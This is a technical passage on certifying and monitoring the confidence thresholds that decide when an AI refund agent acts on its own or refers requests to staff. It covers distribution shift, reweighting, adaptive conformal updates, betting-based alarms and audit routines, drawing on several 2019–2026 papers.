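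Giving recent cases more weight can limit how much the guarantee weakens as the distribution drifts. Suppose the distribution drifts by at most 0.01 percentage points of total variation with each request. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, the bound allows a loss of about 10 percentage points. If each case instead has 0.99 times the weight of the next, more recent one, the bound falls to 2 points, but the weights add up to only 99, so the threshold depends on much less data. After a sudden change, about 300 new labelled cases must arrive before these weights bring the bound below 5 points.

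Barber and colleagues tested conformal intervals with a 90% target on two and a half years of Australian electricity data. Ordinary intervals contained the true value 85.2% of the time, and intervals that gave recent data more weight contained it 89.0% of the time. When the researchers randomly shuffled the same data, the ordinary intervals reached 89.9%, so the shortfall came from changes over time.

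### Why the distance is usually unknown

The shop can't compute d from its incoming requests, because d also depends on whether the agent is right, and new requests arrive without labels. Suppose a supplier changes the format of the warehouse records, and the agent starts misreading them in 3% of requests but still executes those requests with its usual confidence. The requests and scores look the same as before, but the joint error rate has risen by 3 percentage points.

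Unlabelled data can give a lower limit on d, but not an upper one. In the gift card example, the action rate rises from 40% to 43%, so d must be at least 3%. Even that rise would be hard to detect, since two samples of 1,000 requests can easily differ by 3 points by chance. Comparing the text of the requests doesn't give an upper limit either. Almost every request is worded differently, so two samples would share hardly any texts even if nothing had changed.

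Barber and colleagues show that only changes in the conformal scores matter, which can make the relevant distance much smaller. For a gate, these are changes in the joint distribution of the confidence score and correctness. If customers start writing longer messages but this distribution stays the same, the guarantee is unaffected. Checking that it has stayed the same requires labels. Barber and colleagues leave open whether an operator could tell from the data that the loss of coverage is likely to be large, and note that no method can, without further assumptions, guarantee coverage for cases unlike any past ones.

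The loss is also added to the target rather than scaled with it, so it is proportionally largest for strict targets. If the shop allows the wrong account in 0.1% of refund calls, a distance of 1% raises the limit to 1.1%, eleven times the target.

### Reweighting the calibration set for a new mix of requests

The shop can do better if only the mix of requests has changed, and the agent is as likely as before to be right about any given request. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by w, the number of times more common such a case is now than when the calibration set was collected. In the version that Angelopoulos and colleagues give for conformal risk control, the operator takes the most permissive threshold for which

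(total weight of executed errors + w_new) / (total weight of all cases + w_new) ≤ α

When all weights equal 1, this is the ordinary rule. Bai and Jin add the same kind of weights to their method for batches.

In the earlier example, large refunds accounted for 20 of the 400 refunds executed under threshold B and 4 of the 10 errors. Suppose they made up 50 of the 1,000 labelled proposals. If large refunds rise from 5% to 25% of requests, each large case gets a weight of 5 and each remaining case a weight of 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79. The executed refunds still have a total weight of 400, but the errors have a total weight of 24.7 instead of 10. The estimated executed error rate is therefore 6.2%, up from 2.5%. The joint rate is only about 2.5%, so B still passes the weighted rule with a 5% target.

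Weighting makes the data go less far. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

This gives 543 for the shop's 1,000 cases and 217 for the 400 executed ones. The estimate also depends heavily on 20 large refunds, whose 4 errors account for 20 of the 24.7 weighted errors.

The shop knows these weights because it can count large refunds. In general, the operator has to estimate how much more common each kind of case has become, using unlabelled requests from before and after the change. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the old requests from the new ones. If it gives a request probability p of being new, the weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). Probabilities near 1 therefore produce very large weights. One of their classifiers sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which would make the weight infinite, so they limited all probabilities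 to between 0.01 and 0.99.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted intervals on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a 90% coverage target. After they artificially changed the mix of measurements, ordinary intervals covered 82.2% of the outcomes. Weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. But each measurement had only five input features, and the change followed a simple formula. Weights for free-text requests would be much harder to estimate. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if the change comes entirely from one simple variable, such as customer type, you only need to estimate how that variable has changed.

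Weights can't help with requests that were absent from the calibration set. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that weighted conformal prediction requires that anything that can occur now could also have occurred in the calibration data. Gift cards fail this condition, since there are no labelled gift card refunds to give more weight to. Rare cases that have become common are almost as difficult. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes an example where a small group becomes 21 times as common while everything else stays almost the same. Simple high-probability bounds then treat the whole calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller, which would leave the shop with about 48 cases. The paper derives sharper bounds that avoid some of this loss.

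### When the same request becomes more error-prone

Reweighting also fails when the agent becomes more or less likely to be right about the same request. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) separates the two problems. For losses between 0 and 1, the difference between the true risk and the weighted estimate is at most

Δ_shift + Δ_w × Δ_s

Δ_w is the average error in the weights, and Δ_s is half the range over which the risk varies from one input to another. If the weights are off by 0.2 on average and the risk ranges from 0 to 30%, the product of Δ_w and Δ_s is 0.2 × 15%, or 3 percentage points. Δ_shift is the average change in risk for the same inputs, and better weights can't reduce it. If a new model makes more mistakes on the same requests, all the weights are 1, so weighting doesn't change the threshold.

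Changing the prompt can push the risk above its target. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold for a 10% risk target using one prompt template, then applied it to two others. The measured risk was 7.8% with a more formally worded template and 20.3% with one that asked the model to reason step by step. An operator could hardly have known beforehand which change was harmless. Setting a new threshold on examples answered with the reasoning template lowered the risk to 6.7%. According to the paper, a few hundred labelled examples are enough for this.

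Other agents can change the scores as well. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers models that an operator calibrates alone but then uses in a group, where each model reads the others' answers. A model that tends to agree with its peers may then answer the same question differently or with different confidence. Weights based on the questions can't correct for this, because the questions haven't changed. An attacker who controls one of the agents could also cause such a shift deliberately.

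### Measured failures on new data

Alves and Vermeersch took the trained score that had performed best on their original questions and applied it, without retraining, to 8,724 questions from six other datasets. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the executed error rate (the share of accepted answers that were wrong) rose from about 5% to 12%. The gate also accepted fewer of the correct answers, 63% instead of 76%.

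The language model answered 65% of the new questions correctly, down from 81%. Alves and Vermeersch say that their data don't separate the effect of this lower base accuracy from the effect of the change in the scores. A rough calculation suggests that the lower base accuracy explains most of the drop in accuracy at the fixed threshold. If the gate had accepted the same proportions of right and wrong answers as before, the lower base accuracy alone would have reduced the accuracy of accepted answers to about 89%. So a threshold can fail because the model makes more errors, even when the score separates right answers from wrong ones as well as it did before.

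Choosing a new threshold restored 95% accuracy on the new datasets, but the gate could then accept only 20.7% of answers, compared with 62.1% on the original datasets. Even this figure is optimistic, because Alves and Vermeersch chose the new threshold on the same answers they used to evaluate it. With token probability as the confidence score instead, the share accepted fell from 15.4% to 0.3%, and none of the remaining scores allowed more than 0.4%. These results come from one small model answering questions, so the size of the drop may not carry over to agents.

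*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of setting thresholds under several kinds of shift. Its models choose from a list of options, such as the possible topics of a customer's message. The nine shifted test sets included new subjects, changes in how often each option was right, requests that fitted none of the specific options, and reworded or reordered options. Each model had three training runs, which made 27 tests per model. The table shows how often the executed error rate exceeded a 10% target.

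| Score and threshold rule | Tests over target, 0.6-billion-parameter model | Tests over target, 4-billion-parameter model | Average action rate, smaller / larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction sets, act if only one option remains | 14 | 9 | 53.6% / 73.8% |
| Highest option probability, certified threshold | 15 | 5 | 43.4% / 55.5% |
| Trained uncertainty score, certified threshold | 5 | 3 | 37.9% / 55.8% |
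| Full SHIFT-JEV method | 4 | 6 | 33.3% / 60.1% |

The researchers certified the thresholds in the second and third rows with the same fixed-order test on the same calibration data, which included two practice shifts. Only the score differed, so a better score can make a threshold more robust. Saeed and colleagues suggest that the meaning of the highest probability depends on how many options a task has, and that the trained score takes this number into account. The prediction sets did badly partly because they come with no guarantee that bounds the executed error rate.

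None of the certificates covered the nine test shifts, and the 27 tests share many of the same questions, so the counts allow only a rough comparison. The full method, which adds checks for unfamiliar inputs, did no better overall than the simpler trained score. With a 5% target, it had no violations on either model, but only because it let through 0.0% of the shifted cases for the smaller model and 1.4% for the larger one. On two of the test sets, the smaller model was wrong in 30 to 60% of even the 5% of decisions it was most confident in, so no usable threshold could have met a 10% target.

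### What filters for unfamiliar inputs catch and miss

An operator can add a filter that refers unfamiliar cases to a person before the gate looks at their scores. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, built one for a system that translates English instructions into formal specifications for robots. The filter turns each instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and measures the average distance to the nearest instructions in a reference set. It then compares this distance with those of m other past instructions:

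p = (1 + number of past instructions at least as far away) / (m + 1)

The filter rejects the instruction if p is below δ. With 50 past instructions and δ at 5%, it rejects the new instruction when at most one past instruction was at least as far from the reference set. If the new instruction is exchangeable with the past ones, the chance of rejection is at most δ. This limits false alarms but does not bound how many unfamiliar instructions the filter misses.

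Suppose the shop's filter in the gift card example refers 5% of familiar requests at random. It would then have to refer about two thirds of the gift card requests to bring the error rate among executed actions back below 5%. It might do this if those requests mention gift cards, because no earlier request did.

Wang and colleagues set their filter's threshold on instructions of one difficulty level and tested it on instructions of another. GPT-5.2 wrote the specifications, and the target joint error rate was 10%.

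| Threshold set on | Used on | Joint error rate, no filter | Joint error rate, with filter | Rejected by filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | 6.1% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| Easy | Medium | 6.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Easy | Hard | 8.3% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| Medium | Easy | 10.9% | 2.6% | 39.5% |
| Medium | Medium | 12.5% | 11.0% | 5.4% |
| Medium | Hard | 12.3% | 7.6% | 25.3% |
| Hard | Easy | 10.9% | 2.6% | 32.1% |
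| Hard | Medium | 15.1% | 15.1% | 2.6% |
| Hard | Hard | 13.7% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

When the instructions differed in difficulty from the calibration set, the error rate exceeded 10% in four of six cases without the filter and in only one with it. The filter lowered the error rate most, from 10.9% to 2.6%, when a threshold set on medium or hard instructions was applied to easy ones, but it rejected 32 to 40% of the easy instructions. When a threshold set on hard instructions was applied to medium ones, the filter rejected only 2.6% of them and left the error rate at 15.1%, apparently because it classified most medium instructions as similar to hard ones.

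The table is weaker evidence about the effect of shift itself. Wang and colleagues write that the error rate rose in all six cases, but in their own figures it was higher than on the threshold's own level in only three. Two of the three thresholds also missed the target on their own level, where nothing had shifted, although the same two levels had error rates of 9.7% and 9.4% in the paper's main test.

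Filters of this kind also reject a lot of good work. In the four settings where the filter made a substantial difference, 28 to 61% of the translations it rejected, but the gate would have accepted, were correct. Unfamiliar cases are not necessarily difficult. When Saeed and colleagues predicted errors using only distance from familiar inputs, the AUROC was 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one, which is about chance.

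More seriously, a filter that reads only the request can't detect a change anywhere else. In one test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so every possible answer was wrong. Their filter flagged none of these cases as unfamiliar, because the question's text hadn't changed. The gate still let through about 60% of them on average. For the same reason, a filter on the shop's refund requests would miss a new returns policy, a changed warehouse record or an updated model.

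Some changes are visible only across many cases. When Saeed and colleagues changed how often each option was right, detectors based on confidence or embeddings flagged the change in at most 1% of simulated streams. A test that compared how often the model chose each option caught 95% of the changes with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 cases. It also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams.

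Detecting a change doesn't reveal which threshold would now be safe. After an alarm, the full method switched to a stricter threshold prepared in advance. On exam questions, the switch reduced the share of streams with an executed error rate above 10% from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On customer requests that often fitted none of the listed topics, the switch raised the smaller model's share from 20% to 38%.

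### Changes that should void the certificate

The shop should treat its certified error rate as applying only to one version of the system and one kind of traffic. It should record both with the threshold, and stop relying on the certified rate if either changes in a way that could affect errors or scores.

| Change | What to do until the threshold has been fixed again |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or confidence score | Refer all refunds, or keep the old version running |
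| New tool or record format, or input from other agents | Refer every refund that depends on it |
| New returns policy or definition of an error | Refer the affected refunds and relabel the old cases |
| New product, language or sales channel | Refer all requests of the new kind |
| Signs that users or attackers are exploiting the gate | Refer requests that fit the pattern, or all refunds if the pattern is unclear |
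| Different shares of known kinds of request | Reweight the old cases, and keep the threshold only if it still passes |

If the shop buys its model from a supplier, it also needs a fixed version or advance notice of updates, since an update would otherwise void the certificate without the shop knowing.

The shop doesn't need a new threshold after every change. It can test the old one on newly labelled cases, with no correction for multiple tests because it is testing a single threshold chosen beforehand. If at most 12 of 400 newly labelled refunds above threshold B were wrong, the shop could conclude with 95% confidence that the executed error rate is at most 5%. If the true rate were still 2.5%, B would pass this test about 80% of the time. With the minimum sample of 59 refunds, it would pass only about 22% of the time.

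Very small samples can also produce poor new thresholds. After retraining their models on new kinds of task, Saeed and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind with 160 labelled cases and a target error rate of 10%. For customer requests, the smaller model acted on 44.5% of cases, and 4.5% of those decisions were wrong. For financial news, it acted on only 1.2% of cases, and 40% of those decisions were wrong.

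## Updating and monitoring the threshold while the agent runs

The shop may not learn of every change that invalidates its certificate, so it has to keep labelling some requests after launch. It can then use a formula to adjust the threshold after each result, or keep the threshold fixed and watch for evidence that it has become unsafe.

### Moving the threshold after each result

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a simple formula for prediction sets. Their method keeps a working error level αₜ, which usually starts at the target α. A lower level gives larger sets. After each case, the method changes the level:

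αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss makes the next set larger, and a hit makes it slightly smaller.

The level can't drift far. Below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so it can't miss and the level rises again. Above 1, the set is empty, so it always misses and the level falls. No step is as large as γ, so the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

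final level − starting level = γ × (αT − number of misses)

The left side is bounded, so the average miss rate can differ from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This holds for any sequence of cases, without assuming exchangeability or anything else about the data, but it applies only to the long-run average. With a step size of 0.01, a target of 5% and 1,000 cases, the limit is 0.96/10, or 9.6 percentage points. After 100,000 cases, it is about 0.1 points.

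For a gate, the same idea moves the threshold directly:

new threshold = old threshold + γ × (err − α)

Now err is 1 if the agent executes a wrong refund, and 0 if it executes a right one or refers the request. With the same step size and target, each executed error raises the threshold by 0.0095 and each request without one lowers it by 0.0005, so 19 requests without an error offset one error. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold may rise above 1, the error rate over T requests exceeds the target by at most (1 + γ − starting threshold)/(γT). Over 1,000 requests, the excess is at most 1.1 percentage points if the threshold starts at 0.9, and 9.6 points if it starts at 0.05.

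The update controls the joint error rate, because referred requests count as requests without an error. In the refund example, it would keep lowering the threshold until about 5% of all requests led to a wrong refund. The threshold would then be close to threshold A, where 8.2% of executed refunds are wrong. The shop could instead update only after executed refunds, which would control the long-run executed error rate. But if the threshold ever rose above every score, the agent would execute nothing, so no update would ever lower it.

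### How errors can cluster within a good average

Suppose the threshold starts at 0.9, and 1,000 requests without an executed error lower it to 0.4. Then a group of fraudsters sends requests that all score 0.8 and should all be refused. The agent pays 43 of them in a row before the threshold rises above 0.8. The joint error rate over all 1,043 requests is 4.1%, still below 5%, because the 1,000 earlier requests offset the 43 errors.

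A larger step size reacts faster to each error, but it also loosens the gate faster in quiet periods. With a step size of 0.05, the threshold would fall to −1.6 before the fraud began, and the burst would last 51 refunds. Keeping the threshold from falling below 0 would end the burst after 17 refunds, but the threshold would still swing much more in ordinary weeks. Gibbs and Candès describe the same trade-off and chose 0.005 when they tested their adaptive method by predicting the volatility of share prices with a 90% coverage target. Their method's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected from chance, even for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed method failed badly. They show results for four shares, chosen because the fixed method had failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

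According to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), the original method's guarantee for shorter periods required three unrealistic conditions: the amount of shift is known, the data come from a hidden Markov model, and the prediction model is never refitted. The 2022 paper removes these conditions and bounds the gap between the level in use and the ideal one. This bound still applies over a stretch of cases, so an operator who can't tolerate 43 wrong payments in a row needs a different tool.

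### Betting against an unsafe threshold

If the shop repeats the binomial test every day and opens the gate the first time it passes, an unsafe threshold may well pass given enough days, because each test is another chance to pass by luck. A betting test remains valid even if the shop checks the results after every refund.

The shop opens an imaginary account with €1 and bets against the claim that the threshold is unsafe, meaning that each refund above it has at least an α chance of being wrong. For a bet size c, a right refund multiplies the account by 1 + cα, and a wrong one by 1 − c(1 − α). If the chance of an error is p, the expected multiplier is

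1 + c(α − p)

This is at most 1 whenever p is at least α, so if the claim is true, the account isn't expected to grow. Ville's inequality then gives

P(the account ever reaches 1/δ) ≤ δ

To see why, suppose the shop closes the account as soon as it reaches €20. The expected final balance can't exceed the initial €1, so the chance that the account ever reaches €20 is at most one in twenty. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) stresses that this bound holds for all times at once, whereas the simpler Markov inequality holds only for one time fixed beforehand. If the shop keeps the gate closed until the account reaches €20, the chance of ever releasing a threshold that has been unsafe throughout is therefore at most 5%.

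With a 5% target and c at 0.526, each right refund multiplies the account by 1.026 and each wrong one halves it. The account reaches €20 after 116 right refunds without an error, and each error takes about 27 more right refunds to make up. With the largest permitted bet, the account reaches €20 after 59 right refunds, the same minimum as the binomial test, but a single error leaves it at zero permanently. On the shop's labelled data, threshold B's account would end at about €24 and pass, with 390 right and 10 wrong refunds, while threshold A's would end at almost nothing.

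The 1/δ level is stricter than necessary for a monitor that runs only for a limited time. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate a lower level for a fixed horizon. An operator who keeps monitoring past that horizon may lose the guarantee, so the lower level suits a deployment with a set end date, such as one for a holiday season, better than an open-ended launch.

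*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) computes a running bound on the executed error rate differently, by dividing an upper bound on the joint error rate by a lower bound on the action rate. With ordinary 95% bounds for threshold B, this gives about 1.7% ÷ 37%, or roughly 4.5%. The direct bound from the executed refunds alone was 4.2%, and it requires only one bound to hold instead of two.

### Conformal Selective Acting

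*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) turns the betting test into a complete gate. Its running example is a hospital that keeps retraining its assistant's model on its own data, under a contract that allows at most 5% of the released answers to be flagged. The method keeps a separate betting account for each of 15 thresholds. It releases nothing until an account grows large enough to certify its threshold, and from then on it uses the loosest certified threshold.

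The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the executed error rate at every moment is at most the target plus an allowance for drift and a term that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of executed actions. It depends on several conditions:

- The software must fix the model and the score for each case before it learns the outcome.
- The executed error rate must rise as the gate loosens. Khosravi and Huo fit a rising curve to held-out data to bring this about, but such a curve can't keep the condition true after conditions change.
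- The loosest safe threshold must not become stricter while a certificate is in force, or must move only within a known limit. In their own live test on maths problems, it appeared to become stricter after three of seven updates to the model.
- An automatic verifier must judge answers reliably. It also has to judge the withheld ones, because the accounts for looser thresholds need those results.

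The main experiments used eight question sets, with base error rates from 5% to 34%, and ran each set ten times at each of six target error rates. After a burn-in of 500 released answers, the running error rate never exceeded the target in any of the 480 runs. The table shows one target for each question set and compares the method with adaptive conformal inference. The last column is the adaptive method's action rate multiplied by its executed error rate.

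| Questions | Target | Action rate, Selective Acting | Executed error rate, Selective Acting | Executed error rate, adaptive | Joint error rate, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | 20% | 39.4% | 11.4% | 23.2% | 17.4% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 20% | 63.5% | 15.1% | 21.8% | 18.5% |
| Financial arithmetic | 20% | 49.9% | 8.2% | 24.1% | 17.1% |
| Clinical notes | 20% | 28.9% | 6.7% | 20.3% | 19.7% |
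| School maths | 5% | 71.7% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Health licensing exam | 20% | 62.2% | 16.2% | 21.8% | 18.4% |
| Science | 10% | 56.2% | 7.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Legal holdings | 25% | 49.8% | 20.3% | 28.0% | 22.6% |

Adaptive conformal inference is designed to keep the joint error rate at or below the target, and it did so on all eight question sets. Khosravi and Huo count it as violating the target in every run because its executed error rate exceeded the target at some moment, but the method isn't designed to limit that rate or to meet its target at every moment. Their comparison shows which method suits a contract like the hospital's, but it is little evidence that the adaptive method fails at what it is designed to do.

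Most of these targets are also loose. With a 5% target, the new method released answers on only one of the eight question sets, school maths. Each run went through the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, so the accounts accumulated far more apparent evidence than 565 to 2,880 distinct questions can provide.

With 15 thresholds and δ at 5%, each account must reach €600, which could take a long time in a real deployment with a strict target. At threshold B's error rate of 2.5%, an account with a well-chosen bet would get there after about 800 refunds above the threshold, or 2,000 requests. The paper's formula divides the observed margin by (1 − α)², which gives a bet of only 0.028 here. With that bet, the shop would need about 23,000 requests, nearly three months of traffic at 100,000 a year.

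Another set of tests changed the order of the questions, for example by putting easy ones before hard ones. It covered 16 settings with ten runs each, including three settings that used an ordinary random order. The new method had no violations, while the adaptive one violated the target in 15 settings. But in nine of the 16, the new method released nothing at all, so it could not have violated the target. Eight of those nine were probably the medical exam questions at targets of 5% and 10%, where it also released nothing in the main experiments. The abstract says that the method both stays valid and avoids refusing "on every cell", which the nine refusals contradict.

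The live tests, where the model kept learning between batches, are closer to real use, and Khosravi and Huo again report no violations. For the maths problems, though, they counted a violation only if the error rate exceeded the target plus the statistical allowance. The method's running error rate reached 57.7% against a 40% target without counting as a violation. Yet they marked a fixed threshold as violating in 12 of 20 runs, although its error rate peaked at 44.4%, which is hard to reconcile with the same rule.

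### Kotte's tests on new datasets

Kotte's study of language model outputs also compared fixed and adaptive thresholds under a sudden change. It set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, moving from names in news to names in social media or Wikipedia, and from trivia to search-engine questions. The study tested 16 combinations of model and dataset change, with up to six models. The target for the executed error rate was 10%, but the models were wrong on 40 to 84% of the new cases.

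| Method | Combinations above the 10% target |
|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 14 of 16 |
| Adaptive threshold, at each of seven step sizes | 14 of 16 |
| Monitor with labels for executed cases only | 14 of 16 |
| Monitor with labels for all cases | 0 of 16 |

The last monitor avoided violations by executing almost nothing. The base error rates were so high that even a perfect ranking would have required many referrals, and these scores were far from perfect. On easier data, the same monitor accepted 65% of one model's JSON outputs at a 10% target, with no errors, and 97% of the same model's answers on names in news at a 40% target, with an error rate of 25.8%.

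The adaptive figures are doubtful because the update appears to have the wrong sign. Kotte's gate executes an output when its score is at or above the threshold, so an error should raise the threshold. The printed formula adds γ(α − err), which lowers the threshold after an error. The pseudocode and the appendix theorem have the same sign, and the text describes the same behaviour.

The detailed results suggest that the experiment ran this way too. In half of the combinations, the adaptive gate referred at most 10% of cases, and its error rate was within about two percentage points of the model's base error rate. For the smallest model on social media, about 52% of all cases were executed errors. With a correctly signed update, the same step size and a threshold free to rise above every score, that share could not have exceeded about 18% on a dataset of that size. Kotte also reports that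 adaptation helped under gradual change, reducing violations from 15 of 25 configurations to one. That result comes from an earlier run and also needs checking against the code. None of these figures is a sound basis for an operator to judge adaptive conformal inference.

### Why no method can bound the error chance of the next action

Kotte attributes the failure of adaptive thresholds to missing labels, and proves that an adversary can always force a method's error rate above its target if the method gets labels only for executed cases. In the proof, the adversary makes the first executed action wrong, so the error rate among executed actions is 100%. This argument doesn't depend on the missing labels, because an adversary could do the same to a monitor that had received every label so far.

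The gate has to decide whether to execute an action before the outcome is known. Suppose two shops have identical records of a million correct refunds and receive identical next requests. The next refund is correct at one shop but wrong at the other, where the rules changed overnight. Any gate is equally likely to execute it at both shops. If conditions can change arbitrarily between requests, the gate therefore faces the same limits as one that must be safe in every situation. It can execute at most 5% of the time if it must meet a 5% joint target, and it can't execute anything if it must bound the executed error rate.

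Kotte's full-label monitor bounds the average error probability of all past cases above a threshold. This average is useful evidence about the next case only if conditions change slowly. The drift allowance in Khosravi and Huo's theorem has the same role.

A daily cap on automatic refunds limits losses without any such assumption. At 100,000 requests a year, the agent executes about 110 refunds a day under threshold B. If the payment software stops after 150 automatic refunds a day and each wrong one costs €40, the agent's errors can't cost more than €6,000 a day, whatever has changed. The software has to enforce the cap outside the agent. The shop can also limit the size of each payment.

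### Missing, late and unreliable labels

Which labels are missing depends on the application. A trading agent may learn how its own trades turned out but not how the blocked ones would have. With labels only for executed actions, an operator can learn that a threshold is too loose but cannot confirm that a looser one would be safe. In that case, the accounts for looser thresholds in Khosravi and Huo's method stop growing.

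The refund shop has the opposite problem. Staff decide every referred request, so those proposals all get labels, but an executed refund gets one only if the customer complains or somebody checks it. If updates relied on complaints, they would keep loosening the threshold as long as overpaid customers said nothing.

Random audits solve this but delay certification. If the shop audits each executed refund with the same probability, it can bet only on the audited ones, since a random sample has the same expected error rate as the whole. Khosravi and Huo prove that their guarantee still holds under random auditing, and that auditing one case in ten raises the upper bound on the expected time to certification about tenfold. In their test, the first certificate took 70 cases on average when every case was checked and 705 when a tenth were. The final error rates were well below the 40% target,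 but the running rate crossed it in 6 of 20 runs with a tenth checked, compared with 1 of 20 with full checking.

Labels may also come late. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies adaptive thresholds when an operator learns outcomes only after a delay and can track only a limited number of cases at once, such as patients in follow-up or answers awaiting human annotation. If the shop learns about errors after two weeks, about 3,800 requests arrive during the delay. Treating them all as error-free would lower the threshold by 1.9, almost twice the full range of the score. The shop should update the threshold only when a label arrives, and even then the gate will be responding to conditions from two weeks earlier.

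An imperfect judge can make a guarantee too weak or too strict, depending on which mistakes it makes. If it misses errors, the actual error rate can be higher than the certified one, as with labels based on complaints. If it instead reverses 10% of verdicts at random, in both directions, threshold B's 2.5% error rate would look like 12%, and the gate would never open. Khosravi and Huo tested only symmetric reversals like these, and found that error rates stayed below the target while the action rate fell from 60% to 35% at the highest noise level. A judge that misses errors would be more dangerous, so the shop should have people recheck a random sample of the refunds the judge approved.

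### A working routine for the refund agent

The shop could launch with threshold B, keep it fixed, and focus on audits. After the agent executes refunds, software would pick some at random to audit, so neither the agent nor a fraudster could predict which ones. The auditor would work from the order and warehouse records instead of the agent's notes. About 2% of referred requests, or 23 a week, would also get a second review from someone who hasn't seen the first decision. The shop could then measure the reviewers' own error rate and judge whether their decisions are good enough to serve as labels.

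For the alarm, the shop reverses the bet and wagers against the claim that the threshold is still safe, meaning that the executed error rate is at most 5%. Each audited refund multiplies the account by 0.95 if it is right and by 1.95 if it is wrong. Before launch, the shop writes down these numbers, the alarm level and the definition of an error, so that nobody can dispute them when the balance starts to rise.

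A single account would react too slowly to a later change in the error rate. After 400 audited refunds at an error rate of 2.5%, it would typically hold about two millionths of a euro, and it would have to recover that loss before it could reach the alarm level. The shop can instead open a new €1 account every week and leave the old ones running. With 52 accounts a year and an alarm level of €1,040 for each, the chance of any false alarm during the year is at most 52/1,040, or 5%.

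The delay before an alarm depends mostly on how many refunds the shop audits. Suppose gift cards arrive as in the earlier example and raise the executed error rate to 9.2%. An account opened at that point needs about 470 audited refunds to reach €1,040. The table assumes that each audit takes two minutes and that labels arrive without delay.

| Share of executed refunds audited | Audit time in a normal week | Typical time to alarm | Wrong refunds executed by then |
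|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26 hours | 4 days | 43 |
| 50% | 13 hours | 8 days | 86 |
| 20% | 5 hours | 20 days | 216 |
| 10% | 2.6 hours | 40 days | 432 |

These are averages, and chance could double the delay. More frequent audits of requests that look new would catch the problem with gift cards sooner, but the shop would then have to weight the results by how likely each refund was to be audited, or keep a separate account for each group. A worse failure would show up much faster. If every executed refund were suddenly wrong, a new account would trigger the alarm after 11 audited refunds.

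After an alarm, the shop refers every request to staff, because the alarm doesn't show which stricter threshold would be safe. This raises the staff's load from about 1,150 requests a week to 1,920. The shop has to plan for that before launch, either by arranging reserve staff or by accepting slower refunds.

During this time, the agent keeps proposing refunds but doesn't execute them, and staff decide each request before seeing the agent's proposal. Every proposal gets a label, including those below the threshold, so the shop collects about 400 new labelled refunds above B in half a week. It should use only cases from after the change. If all the errors involve gift cards, the shop can always refer gift card requests to staff and test B on the rest, using cases that arrived after it chose the new rule.

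Every reopening is another chance to certify a bad threshold by luck. Khosravi and Huo divide the allowed failure probability δ among the reopenings, so the total never exceeds δ however many there are. The j-th reopening gets 6δ/(π²j²), which for a δ of 5% is 3.0% for the first, 0.76% for the second and 0.34% for the third. With 400 newly labelled refunds above B, the shop could reopen with at most 11 errors the first time, 9 the second and 8 the third. If it finds more errors than that, it has to collect more cases or improve the agent.
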